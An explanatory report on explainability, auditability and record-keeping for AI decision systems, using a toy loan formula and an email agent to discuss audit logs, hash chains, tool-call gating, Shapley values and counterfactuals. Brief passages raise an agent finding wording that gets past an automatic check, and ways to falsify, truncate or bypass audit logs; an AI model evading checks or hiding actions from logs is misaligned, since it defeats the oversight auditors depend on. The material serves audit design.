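# Explainability and Auditability of AI Decision-Making Systems

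## The claim and the terms it uses

Explainability and auditability are properties that regulators, companies and researchers ask for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that help make decisions about people. Banks use such systems to score loan applications, employers to sort job candidates, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. A decision system consists of the software whose output determines or influences a decision, together with the people and procedures around it. In older systems, a person wrote the rules, and anyone with the source code could read them. Many current systems use models fitted to data, and a large model can have billions of numerical parameters, few of which mean anything on their own. People call such a system a black box because they can see its inputs and outputs but little of what happens in between.

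A common argument runs from this opacity to a conclusion about responsible use. An organisation must see a decision before it can explain it, must explain it before anyone can audit it, and must have the system audited before it can run the system responsibly. Said in one breath, this sounds like a single thought. It contains four separate conditionals:

1. Without a record of a decision, nobody can explain or audit it.
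2. Without an interpretable model, one whose workings a person can follow, nobody can explain its decisions.
3. Without an explanation of its decisions, nobody can audit a system.
4. Without explanation or audit, nobody can use a system responsibly.

Versions of all four have been published. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) holds that without a record, people disadvantaged by a decision cannot learn why it was made, and organisations cannot trace their errors. *The Need for Standardised Explainability* (Benchekroun, Rahimi and colleagues, 2020) comes close to requiring an interpretable model. It says that explaining a decision means showing how the model's parameters enter into it, but it accepts approximations where the model is too complex for that. *Black Box AI*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, says that when a model's mechanisms are hidden,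 "You can't audit how it reached a decision." Christian Debes, who heads data analytics and AI at SPRYFOX, says in Help Net Security's *AI got it wrong with high confidence. Now what?* (2026) that a system becomes a liability once its outputs affect people or money and nobody in the room can say why it produced them.

Each conditional states a requirement, which is a much stronger claim than that one thing helps with another. A single sound audit without an explanation would refute the claim that audits need explanations, however many other audits explanations had made easier. Together, the conditionals imply that an organisation whose model nobody can follow cannot explain its decisions, so cannot have them audited, and so cannot use the model responsibly. Nobody can yet follow a large language model (a model trained on text, which produces text) all the way from input to output, so the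 argument would imply that nearly every chatbot now in commercial use is being used irresponsibly.

The claim about responsible use can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, an organisation needs both explanation and audit to use a system responsibly. On the lenient reading, either is enough. But if audits need explanations, a system without explanations cannot be audited either, so even the lenient reading implies that it cannot be used responsibly.

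### How the four run together

*AI isn’t the risk — not being able to explain it is* (2026), a column on the trade site CIO.com for executives who run company computer systems, shows how easily the four merge. It opens with the question of whether companies can run AI responsibly once it is part of daily operations. It lists questions that come up after a failure, including why the system flagged a particular person and who owns the outcome, and rejects "we cannot see inside it" as a reply. It proposes explainability, the ability to "explain what happened and why, in plain language, with evidence we can stand behind". It then counts as explainability a trace of the data and context behind each output, evidence for audits and investigations, and a named owner for every workflow.

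These demands are sensible, but a company can meet any one of them without meeting the others. For example, it can log every step of a system that nobody understands, or name an owner without keeping a log. Using one word for all of them gives the false impression that a company that buys a tool for explaining models also has a record and an audit.

### A loan rule and an email agent

Two examples help to keep the demands apart. In the first, a small lender scores applicants with the formula

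score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + years in work,

with income and debt in tens of thousands, and approves anyone who scores 10 or more. One applicant earns 50,000 a year, owes 20,000 and has worked for three years. Her score is 2 × 5 − 3 × 2 + 3 = 7, and the lender refuses her. Real credit models use more inputs and less tidy weights. The toy version is useful because nothing in it is hard to follow, so any difficulty that remains in explaining or auditing it must come from somewhere other than the model.

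The other example is an agent, a system built on a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, with no person directing each step. A company lets its agent read customer records and send emails, so an employee can tell it to remind customers about unpaid invoices and leave it to choose the recipients and wording. The company is the deployer, the organisation that uses the model in its own work. It rents the model from the provider, which made the model and does not let deployers inspect its inner workings.

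### Visibility, interpretability and explanation

Writers on the subject do not agree on what its terms mean. Benchekroun and colleagues complain that people use "interpretable", "auditable" and "explainable" interchangeably. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) describes a taxonomy, meant to end such misunderstandings, that treats transparency and interpretability as parts of explainability. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, find several meanings of "explicability" in European and French legal texts alone. Some of the disagreement over whether audits need explainability is therefore about words, so it is useful to define the terms.

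Visibility means that a record is available showing that a decision was made, on what input, by what version of the system, and with what effect. This differs from understanding the model. Suppose the applicant owed 10,000 but a clerk entered 20,000. Her correct score was 10, so the lender should have approved her. Even someone who fully understood the formula could not find the mistake without a record of the input. Visibility is also narrower than transparency, which TechTarget's *How to ensure AI transparency, explainability and trust* describes as a view of how an organisation designs, trains, deploys and governs its systems. A lender could publish all of that and still keep no record of its individual decisions.

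Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model itself turns inputs into outputs. The loan formula is about as interpretable as a model can be, since the applicant could check her own score by hand. The language model behind the email agent has very little interpretability.

An explanation tells a particular person why a particular decision came out as it did, and what it should include depends on who that person is. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets to Validate Absolute and Relative Position* (2025), a computer-vision paper, observes that a data scientist judges an explanation by how much it shows of the actual decision criteria, while an end user needs grounds on which to judge the decision itself. When a lender rejects a loan application, for example, its analyst wants to see the weights, while the applicant wants to know that her debt took six points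 off her score and that she would have got the loan with 10,000 less debt.

Interpretability is therefore a property of a model, while an explanation is something one person gives another. A lender can use a readable formula and still send out one-line refusals, so that its customers are judged by an interpretable model but receive no explanation. It is more contentious whether people can receive an explanation of a model that is not interpretable. Engineers do produce post-hoc explanations for models that nobody can follow directly. A separate method generates these after the decision, usually by estimating which inputs mattered most. The worry is about their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation names what actually produced the decision. An unfaithful explanation can be very convincing, and the computer-vision paper repeats a warning that researchers who rely on human ratings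 of explanations may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones.

### Audit and auditability

An audit is a structured, independent check of a system against a stated standard, based on evidence. This is close to the definition in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025). The stated standard separates an audit from general exploration. *Just AI Governance* adds the practical terms the parties must settle: the audit's scope, the auditor's rights of access, the criteria, the form of the report, the corrective actions and how much the public gets to see.

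Following earlier work by Jakob Mökander, Verma and colleagues distinguish narrow audits from broad ones. A narrow audit feeds a system different inputs and assesses the outputs, which an outsider can often do without the developer's cooperation. A broad audit examines how the organisation governs its systems, so the organisation must give the auditor access. An outcome audit is a narrow audit that compares inputs and outputs with a standard and does not examine the model's internals.

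Auditability is the property of a system and its organisation that makes such checks possible. Verma and colleagues define it as whether a system, including the processes by which people develop, test, deploy and maintain it, can be systematically and independently evaluated against predefined standards, "regardless of whether the system is inherently transparent or explainable". They also call transparency and explainability "critical contributory factors in effective auditability", and count the opacity of black-box models among the significant barriers to auditing. These statements are consistent, because transparency and explainability can help an audit without being necessary for it. However, a reader who quotes only one of them can make the chapter seem to support either side of the argument.

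Other writers tie explainability and auditability more closely together. In *Towards Responsible AI*, a doctoral thesis on the safety and accountability of autonomous systems, Cano Córdoba (2025) writes that without explainability AI remains a black box, which makes it "difficult to audit, improve, or justify its decisions". He draws an analogy with courts, which consider why a defendant acted when they assign guilt, and argues that an inquiry into harm by an AI system must likewise be able to trace why the system acted as it did. The analogy is fair for the cases he has in mind, where harm has occurred and someone must be held responsible. It applies less well to routine checks of whether a lender treats two groups alike, and he doesn't claim that auditing is impossible without explainability.

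These positions differ partly because their definitions differ. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons that language models give for their answers, defines auditability as the ability of outside observers to reconstruct and assess a system's decision-making process. Including reconstruction in the definition comes close to making explanation a requirement. Benchekroun and colleagues instead treat auditability as a less demanding level of understanding than explainability, so a model could be auditable without being explainable. This reverses the order in the popular argument.

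Verma and colleagues write about auditing in two senses when they discuss COMPAS, a program that US courts have used to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. They present it as a failure of auditability because its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret and defendants could not challenge the basis of their scores. They also report that journalists at ProPublica audited its results in 2016 and found that it overpredicted risk for Black defendants, a finding Northpointe disputed. Outsiders could therefore test COMPAS's results, but they could not check how it had arrived at anyone's score.

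### Accountability

Accountability is a relation between people or organisations. In the standard account, given by the political scientist Mark Bovens in 2007, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can question the actor, pass judgement and impose consequences. The lender is an actor in this sense, but the formula is not, because no penalty could affect it. The lender's forum might be a regulator or a court.

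*Follow the Norm* extends the account by treating an AI system as a "proxy actor", only for auditing and without implying guilt. The paper argues that a forum judges the explanation an actor offers and has no access to the actor's inner processes, so a model's stated reasons can serve as evidence even if the model produced them after the fact. This argument is reasonable but limited, because a human forum can also cross-examine a witness and compare the testimony with other evidence. The paper also acknowledges the dispute over whether a model's stated reasons match what produced its output.

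People often confuse accountability with interpretability, but an organisation can appoint someone to be accountable for decisions that nobody can interpret. The lender's head of credit can answer for every refusal whether a three-term formula or a neural network produced the score, and the CIO.com column asks for this kind of named owner. Eloshvili ties the two ideas together in *When AI Makes a Bad Decision, Who’s Liable?*, writing that when nobody can trace the logic of a decision, "you can’t point to a single owner". This argument is stronger when several parties share the work. *Just AI Governance* counts developers, data providers, model providers, deploying organisations, users and regulators among those who bear some responsibility, and if nobody can tell what caused a failure, it is hard to say which of them should put it right.

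### What an auditor may ask

Much of the dispute is easier to resolve once it is clear what the auditor wants to know. An auditor may ask what happened, whether the results meet a standard, or why the system made a particular decision, and each question requires different evidence.

To find out what happened, the auditor needs a record. For the loan, it would show the figures 5, 2 and 3, the version of the formula, the score of 7 and the refusal. For the email agent, it would show which customer records the agent opened, what it sent and to whom, and whether an employee stepped in. An executive at the automation company UiPath, in TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain*, calls model explainability "only half the picture" for this reason. In an insurance example, one agent collects evidence on a claim and routes it for extra scrutiny, another contacts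 the customer or recommends withholding payment, and the insurer has to reconstruct the whole path to find where the decision that mattered took place. UiPath sells software for this, but the point holds regardless.

An auditor can check whether the results meet a standard by comparing the two. Kirat and colleagues describe the "80% rule" from US employment law, under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the rate for other applicants points to discrimination. If a company hires 50% of the men who apply and 20% of the women, the ratio is 20/50, or 0.4, which is half the required ratio. An auditor could run the same calculation on the lender's approvals using each applicant's sex and outcome, without knowing the reason for any refusal. Benchekroun and colleagues expect auditors to ask mostly this type of question: whether the model has bugs, unintended biases or security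 risks, and whether it complies with a data protection law.

An audit needs an explanation only when the auditor asks why a particular decision came out as it did, and then it needs one by definition. The sentence from Palo Alto Networks is about this case, auditing "how it reached a decision", but a hurried reader can take it to mean that nobody can audit the system at all. A line of arithmetic explains the loan formula's decision, but the email agent's decision may be impossible to explain even when the record is complete. If the agent sends a reminder to a customer who paid last week, the log can show that it opened the right record and then sent the email. The log may not show whether the agent misread the payment date or followed a badly worded instruction, and the company would fix those two faults in different ways.

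## Visibility: what a record of a decision must contain

According to the first conditional, nobody can explain or audit a decision without a record of it. To test this, it helps to separate the decision, its record and the mechanism that produced it. An applicant who opens a refusal letter can see that the lender made a decision, an employee who opens the lender's file can see the record, and anyone who reads the lender's formula can see the mechanism. A lender with perfect files and a secret formula can show an auditor the record without the mechanism.

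For a single past decision, the conditional is nearly right. If the lender kept nothing but the applicant still has her payslips and loan statements, an auditor can work out what she should have scored and infer from the refusal that something went wrong. The auditor can't tell that a clerk typed 20,000 instead of 10,000, because that figure existed only in the lender's system. So the information has to survive somewhere, though not necessarily in a log. The email agent's decisions are harder to reconstruct this way, because a language model can respond differently to the same request on a second run, and the customer records will have changed in the meantime.

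An auditor can test a system as a whole even if no records were kept, by feeding a lender's software a thousand invented applications and recording the results. This tests only the version running that day, so it can't show what the lender did last March unless the lender kept the old version.

### Five things an auditor needs from an agent's log

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain when an agent makes the decisions. In its example, a company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it shouldn't have. The company then needs to know what happened, whether the agent followed the rules, and who or what was responsible.

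Their thesis is that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They define accountability as an auditor's ability, from the record alone, to determine whether the system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility for violations. This makes the thesis nearly true by definition. In Bovens's broader sense of accountability, a forum could use the recipient's copy of the email to question and penalise the company, even if the company had logged nothing.

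The useful part of Nian and colleagues' paper is its account of what the record needs. An audit's verdict has five parts: the action, its context, whether the action complied, who was responsible, and how well the evidence is protected. The paper attaches one condition to each part and two measures to each condition.

A short run of the email agent shows how the measures work. An employee asks the agent to remind a customer about an invoice. The agent reads the customer's record and tries to send an email, but an automatic check blocks it. The agent then rewrites the email, gets the employee's approval and sends the new version. The run has four relevant actions: the reading, the blocked attempt, the approval and the sending. The log contains only the reading and the sending. Suppose each entry should include the tool, its input and output, and the time. The entry for the sending includes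 all four, but the entry for the reading includes only the tool and the time. Both entries include the agent's name, but neither includes the name of the employee who gave the instruction. The log is a plain text file that anyone in the company can edit.

| Condition | What the auditor asks | Measures, with their values for this run |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log: 2/4. Record fidelity, the average share of needed fields that survive for the logged actions: (2/4 + 4/4) / 2 = 0.75 |
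| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases in the log, counting each action as a phase: 2/4. Gap burden, the amount missing: 2 steps |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules the log can settle: 1/2, if the rules are "external email needs prior approval" and "no email after 6 p.m." Delay between a violation and the point at which the log reveals it: does not apply unless there is a violation |
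| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from tool to agent to employee: 0/4. Average length of chain recovered: (2 + 2 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 1 |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | Strength of protection, from 0 to 3: 0. Time needed to verify the log: does not apply, since it has no protection to verify |

The measures come in pairs because a failure can show up in one and not the other. A log that lists every tool call but omits the inputs and outputs covers every action, yet an auditor can reconstruct almost nothing from it. A log that covers 90% of an agent's phases may be missing anywhere from one step to a thousand.

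The log in this example makes the run look clean because it leaves out context. An auditor who sees only the read and send steps can't tell that a check blocked an earlier version, and so won't know to ask whether the agent fixed the problem or found wording that got past the check.

An execution counts as auditable when its measures meet thresholds that the organisation sets. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they give no guidance on choosing the thresholds. Several measures compare the log with everything that happened, which an auditor who has only the log doesn't know. These measures are therefore better suited to a test in which someone has watched the whole run than to an investigation after the fact. A company with no rules also gets a perfect score for policy checkability by convention, since there are no rules for the log to leave unsettled. An auditor would have to examine the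 rules before giving that score any weight.

### A missing field can make a rule undecidable

To apply the table's rule that "external email needs prior approval", an auditor needs to know who received the email, when the agent sent it, and whether someone approved it beforehand. The log gives the recipient and the time but has no approval field, so the auditor cannot tell from the log whether an external email complied.

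If a company requires a manager to approve each email before an AI agent sends it, but its log doesn't record approvals, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the company followed its rule. For example, suppose a manager approves an email at 2:00 on Monday and the agent sends it at 2:05, then on Tuesday the agent sends an identical email at 2:05 without approval. The company broke its rule only on Tuesday, but the two log entries are identical except for the date. Any method that uses only the log will give the same answer for both days, so it will be wrong about one of them. Logging more emails in the same format doesn't help, because the new entries will also omit approvals.

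Nian and colleagues state as a proposition that an auditor can decide a rule only if every field the rule requires appears in at least one of the log entries that bear on it. The proof takes one line because the conclusion follows from their definition of "decide", and they call the proposition "not a deep result".

The proposition depends almost entirely on what "required" means. If the log shows that every recipient was a colleague, the company has complied with the rule whether or not anyone gave approval, so the auditor doesn't need the approval field. Yet the rule would still count as undecidable under the proposition as stated. The two afternoons suggest a more exact version, in which a missing field matters when its value could change the verdict and nothing else in the log reveals that value.

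Adding an approval field solves the problem only if the company designs it well. The field needs an explicit value for "none", because a blank could mean either that nobody approved the email or that nobody recorded the approval. It should also identify the exact text that the person approved, so that approval of one draft is not mistaken for approval of another.

The proposition covers only structural rules, which a machine can check from recorded fields. A rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer is not structural, because it depends on what the email's words would reveal to its reader. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem, although resolving the improper-disclosure complaint in their example may well require one.

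### Detecting changes to the log

A company under investigation has a reason to edit its log. A hash chain makes edits detectable. A hash function H turns any text into a short string of fixed length, and with a good one it is practically impossible to find two texts that give the same string. If eᵢ is the i-th entry in the log, its hash is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁),

so each hash depends on the current entry and, through the previous hash, on every entry before it.

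A toy version can be checked by hand. Let H(e, h) be the remainder when 10e + 7h is divided by 97. The chain starts with h₀ = 1, and the log has three entries, coded as 5 for "opened the customer's record", 0 for "no approval" and 9 for "sent the email".

- h₁: 10 × 5 + 7 × 1 = 57, remainder 57
- h₂: 10 × 0 + 7 × 57 = 399, remainder 11
- h₃: 10 × 9 + 7 × 11 = 167, remainder 70

Suppose someone changes the second entry from 0 to 1, which means "approved". An auditor who recomputes h₂ gets 409, which leaves a remainder of 21 and doesn't match the stored 11. If the forger also replaces the 11 with 21, the mismatch moves to the third entry, where the auditor gets 237, which leaves a remainder of 43 instead of the stored 70. To hide the change, the forger must recompute every hash from the altered entry onwards.

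Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian built a small open-source library that works this way (*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026). It uses the standard hash function SHA-256, because anyone could defeat the toy function. The first entry has the fixed word "GENESIS" in place of a previous hash. A verifier recomputes the chain and reports the first entry that doesn't match.

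A chain alone can't expose a forger who can rewrite the whole file, because the forger can recompute all the hashes and the chain will still verify. Cutting entries off the end is even easier. If someone deletes the third entry in the example, the first two still match their hashes. Ojewale and colleagues say that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log, but this works only if the auditor has the latest hash, or at least the number of entries, from somewhere the forger can't reach. They also suggest digital signatures and anchoring the log to an outside timestamping service, either of which would make forgery harder.

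Nian and colleagues grade a log's protection against tampering on four levels. Level 0 has none, level 1 lets people add entries but not delete or reorder them, level 2 adds a hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can verify without relying on the original system. They also point out that signing an old log protects it only from then on, since someone may already have altered it.

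Hashes and signatures cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, or correct an entry that was false when written. Ojewale and colleagues guarantee only that the timeline is "complete relative to the stored log". If the email agent can reach the mail server by a route that bypasses the logger, emails sent that way leave no gap in the chain.

Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, addresses unlogged events by designing agents that can only propose changes. A central component accepts or refuses each proposal and writes exactly one log entry per decision. If it refuses a proposal, the entry includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Sterling proves mathematically that every change to the system's shared state is logged. The email agent would then have to propose sending an email before it could do so, and the log would include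 any refused proposals. The proof assumes that the surrounding software reports outside events accurately. If an employee falsely enters that a manager approved the email by phone, the central component will record the false approval and act on it.

### The evidence and who produced it

Nian and colleagues support their case with three sets of results. They first argue that public agent software isn't ready for audits. An automatic scanner checked the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, and reported 617 security findings. It rated 269 of them critical, and 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

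The scanner looks for exposed passwords and keys, excessive permissions, and code that passes untrusted input to dangerous operations, as its makers Zhang, Nian and Zhao explain in *Agent Audit* (2026). It doesn't measure the quality of logs. Nian and colleagues argue that insecure software can't produce trustworthy records, and an attacker who takes over an agent may indeed be able to falsify its log. But a program can record every tool call in detail or nothing at all, whether or not it is secure, so the 617 findings are at best indirect evidence about auditability.

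The 617 findings are also an uncertain count of security problems. On its makers' own benchmark, the scanner found 40 of 42 known flaws and raised 6 false alarms. On OpenClaw, a large open-source assistant, a later version produced 680 findings, and automatic sorting classed 615 of them as likely false positives. Nian and colleagues report no such sorting for the 617, only that 134 fell in the highest confidence tier. In *AgentLens*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the scanner with their own tool on the agent platform Langflow. Their tool found 11 vulnerabilities that they could trigger in a running agent, and the scanner found none. Lv, Chen and colleagues have a rival tool to promote, but their result is a good reason not to treat the 617 as a "lower bound", as Nian and colleagues do.

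The evidence on added delay is more direct. Aegis, a program from some of the same authors, intercepts each tool call before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It records its actions in a signed, hash-chained log. Across 1,000 calls, the median delay it added was 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set the researchers selected and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

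Nian and colleagues list four steps under the 8.3 milliseconds: extracting the call, making a network round trip, classifying the call and checking it against the rules. They don't list signing or storing the record, although the abstract presents the figure as the time for both checking and recording. Including those steps would probably add little. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes another system for controlling agents' tool calls, reports 0.73 microseconds for one hash-chained log entry, less than a thousandth of a millisecond. A held call also has to wait for a person, which could take minutes or hours and may well be the longer delay for the email agent.

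The third set of results is about what investigators can recover when logs are missing. The method plants a faint statistical signal, like a watermark, in each agent's word choices. An auditor with the key can later estimate which agent wrote which part of a text. In tests with four to six agents, it attributed 82–87% of tokens (words or pieces of words) correctly. In a harder test that stripped out all agent identifiers, attribution fell to 21–25%, compared with 0–4% for other methods. Nian and colleagues don't report a score for random guessing. If the measure is simple accuracy, picking one of four to six agents at random would score 17–25%, so the harder result may be no better than chance.

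The better result still fits the first conditional, because the company has to plant the signal in advance. The signal is a record stored in the text instead of a log. It also identifies only the author, so if the email agent's log disappeared, an auditor might learn which agent wrote the email but not whether anyone had approved it.

All three sets of results depend on tools the researchers built themselves. The paper lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of any commercial system or complete audit from start to finish. Its review of earlier work, which bears more directly on auditability than the scan does, scored eleven published tools and frameworks against the five conditions. None met all five, and protection against tampering and coverage of phases were the most neglected. The scores are the researchers' own judgement, and research papers may not reflect what companies run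 internally. The results make a fair case that checking tool calls adds little delay, but they don't establish how auditable the agents now in use are.

### Recording the people and choices around the system

An agent's log starts when the agent receives a task, after people have already made many of the decisions that matter. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that turns out to be unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions and settings it had, and who approved its release. They observe that companies often have this information scattered across experiment-tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.

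Their design collects it in one log. Small programs send an event to this log whenever someone trains, tests, deploys or reconfigures a model. Every event has the same basic fields, including the time, actor, event type, model and the two hashes. People also log their own decisions, each with an owner, a reason and a scope. These decisions are approvals, waivers of normal controls, and formal statements, for example that the company has a licence for its data. An auditor can then check mechanically whether an approval came before a deployment, which applies the email agent's approval rule to the whole system. Nian and colleagues object that this covers the life of a model but leaves out the tool calls, retries and handovers within a single run. The email agent's owner would need both kinds of record.

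Even a well-designed approval field may not record what the approver saw. TechTarget distinguishes an audit trail, which can show that someone approved a step, from a "decision trail", which also preserves the evidence available, what the AI did with it, and what the reviewer saw, accepted or changed. If a recruiter moves a candidate forward after reading an AI summary of an interview, the record should include the summary, because anything the summary left out couldn't have influenced the recruiter.

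In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) take the widest view of what to record. They call a decision process reviewable if its records let an outsider assess all of it, from the first idea to the consequences. They divide the process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and list twelve steps where an organisation should consider keeping records, such as defining the problem, collecting data and testing the model.

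The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts reviewing a public body's decision mostly ask whether it followed a proper process, and only rarely whether it reached the right result. Public bodies have no general duty to give reasons. One principle is that a decision-maker must consider all relevant information and nothing irrelevant. Cobbe and colleagues argue that a reviewer can test this without understanding the model, by examining which factors its designers chose, what data they trained it on and what went into the particular decision. This argument is persuasive for plainly irrelevant inputs but less so for proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, because a list of inputs doesn't show how much the model relies on each.

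The loan formula shows why the early steps matter. The applicant can read the formula and check her score, but she can't learn from the formula or her file why each unit of debt subtracts three points when a unit of income adds only two. The reason, if there is one, is in whatever the lender wrote down when it chose the weights.

### What a complete record leaves unexplained

Nian and colleagues claim that interpretability needs no condition of its own because record fidelity "largely" captures it. Under the definitions in this report's first section, this is a mistake. Record fidelity measures how many of the fields needed to reconstruct an action's outward effect survive in the log. Suppose a second lender uses a neural network that makes the same decisions as the first lender's formula. Both lenders record every applicant's figures, the version of the model, the score and the result, so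 both have a record fidelity of 1, even though a person can follow the formula but not the network.

Perhaps they mean that the record, not the model, should be understandable. Record fidelity doesn't measure that either, because it measures whether fields are present, not whether anyone can understand them. Cobbe and colleagues treat "comprehensible" as a requirement separate from "accurate" for this reason. A more defensible claim would be that an auditor doesn't need interpretability to reach the kind of verdict Nian and colleagues describe. If the log has an approval field, the auditor can establish that the agent broke the approval rule without knowing how the language model works.

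The loan formula and the recorded figures fully explain a score, but the email agent's log gives only the order of events. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that an audit trail provides a verifiable sequence, "not causal explanation". If the agent reads a customer's file and an old complaint, then writes an email containing a detail that appears in both, the log doesn't show which one the detail came from, or whether the email would have been different without the complaint. In the bank example, the trail shows which version was running and who approved it, but investigators still have to work out why the chatbot gave that customer bad advice.

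One response is to record reasons along with actions. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) proposes an audit trail for agents that captures "not just *what* happened, but *why* the agent decided to act", including its chain of reasoning. However, the paper's sample code records the time, session, function name and any error, with no field for a reason. Adding one would be easy, since many language models write out their reasoning before they act. But an accurate copy of that text proves only that the model produced it, and researchers disagree about how well such text reflects what drove the output.

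### What recording costs

An agent that sends 500 reminders a day, with ten log entries for each, produces about 1.8 million entries a year. Ojewale and colleagues expect large systems to generate millions of records, which nobody can use without software to search them and flag anomalies. Cobbe and colleagues warn that too much information can hide a problem as effectively as too little, whether an organisation overloads its reviewers on purpose or hasn't thought about what they need. Partial records may reveal one fault and lead an investigator to blame the wrong part of the process.

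The log is also a second copy of whatever the system handles. To reconstruct what the email agent did, an auditor wants the customer records it read and the full text of its emails, which is the information the company most needs to protect. Nian and colleagues concede that detailed records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European data protection law that organisations should collect no more personal data than they need. They don't offer a worked-out solution. A log of approvals also shows how quickly and how often each employee approves things. Ojewale and colleagues say that companies shouldn't use audit logs to justify surveillance of workers, and that access to the logs should be logged too.

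Retention limits are hard to apply to a hash chain, because deleting an old entry breaks the links after it. Ojewale and colleagues' design allows the chain to hold only a hash of each email, with the text in a separate store under tighter access controls. The company can then delete the text after a year and the chain will still verify. After that, the auditor can use the hash to confirm that a surviving copy is genuine, but can't recover an email if no copy exists.

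Recording less also has drawbacks, which a company can work out from the proposition about missing fields. It can write down its rules, list the fields each one requires, and log only those. The approval rule needs the recipient, the time and an approval tied to a particular text, so the log can hold a hash of the email instead of its contents. This works for rules the company thought of in advance. But if a customer later complains that an email revealed her medical history, an auditor who has only the hash will have to ask her for a copy.

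## Explanation: whether the model must be interpretable

According to the second conditional, nobody can explain a model's decisions unless a person can follow how the model works. A person can follow the loan formula, so the lender can tell the refused applicant that her income added 10 points, her debt subtracted 6 and her years in work added 3. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that a simple model is its own best explanation, because it represents itself perfectly and is easy to understand.

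Suppose the second lender's neural network, which nobody can read, matches the formula's scores as well as its decisions. The lender's staff can still run the network on altered applications and record how the score changes. Many post-hoc methods work this way. Because the two models return the same scores, such a method gives the same result for both, and anyone can check that result against the formula.

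### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a problem in game theory: how to divide what a group earns among members who contributed unequally. For a model, the members are the inputs, and the amount to divide is the gap between one applicant's score and the average score. The contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the average score among applicants who share this applicant's values for the inputs in S. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected score when input i joins the set. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With three inputs, the weight is 1/3 for coming first, 1/3 for coming last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming in the middle.

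For a linear formula whose inputs are independent, the order makes no difference. Income changes the expected score by its weight times its distance from the mean, whichever inputs came before it, so the formula reduces to

φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − meanᵢ).

Suppose the average applicant earns 60,000, owes 10,000 and has worked for five years, which gives a score of 2 × 6 − 3 × 1 + 5 = 14. The refused applicant's contributions are then

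- income: 2 × (5 − 6) = −2
- debt: −3 × (2 − 1) = −3
- years in work: 1 × (3 − 5) = −2

The contributions add up to −7, the gap between 14 and her score of 7. Lundberg and Lee, who named their version SHAP, prove that Shapley values are the only additive contributions that satisfy this adding-up condition and two others. The other two are that a missing input gets zero, and that an input's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the input counts for at least as much as before.

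An exact calculation needs a value for every set of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million sets, so software usually samples them. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) used 10,000 model runs for each case it explained. It also checked the software on a logistic regression, for which a formula gives the exact values. The software's values had a correlation of 1.000 with the exact values, and the error was below 0.000005.

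Interactions between inputs cause more trouble. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed using a Shapley method to choose the "principal reasons" that US lenders must give refused applicants. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show what such a notice can omit. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would cut the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the lender had recorded the applicant's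 credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no cause to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues don't conclude that lenders should rank reasons by the effect of changing each one alone. If two faults are present and either is enough to trigger a penalty, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place, so this ranking would attribute the penalty to neither.

### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose describing a change in the facts that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells someone that it refused her a loan because she earned £30,000, and that it would have offered her one if she had earned £45,000. To find such a statement, a program searches for the altered applicant x′ that minimises

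λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the model's score, y′ is the target score and x is the real applicant. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant. The program raises λ step by step until the altered applicant's score is close enough to the target. For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

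where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how far input k typically lies from its median. Dividing by it puts income and years in work on a common scale. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squared ones, favours answers that change only one or two inputs.

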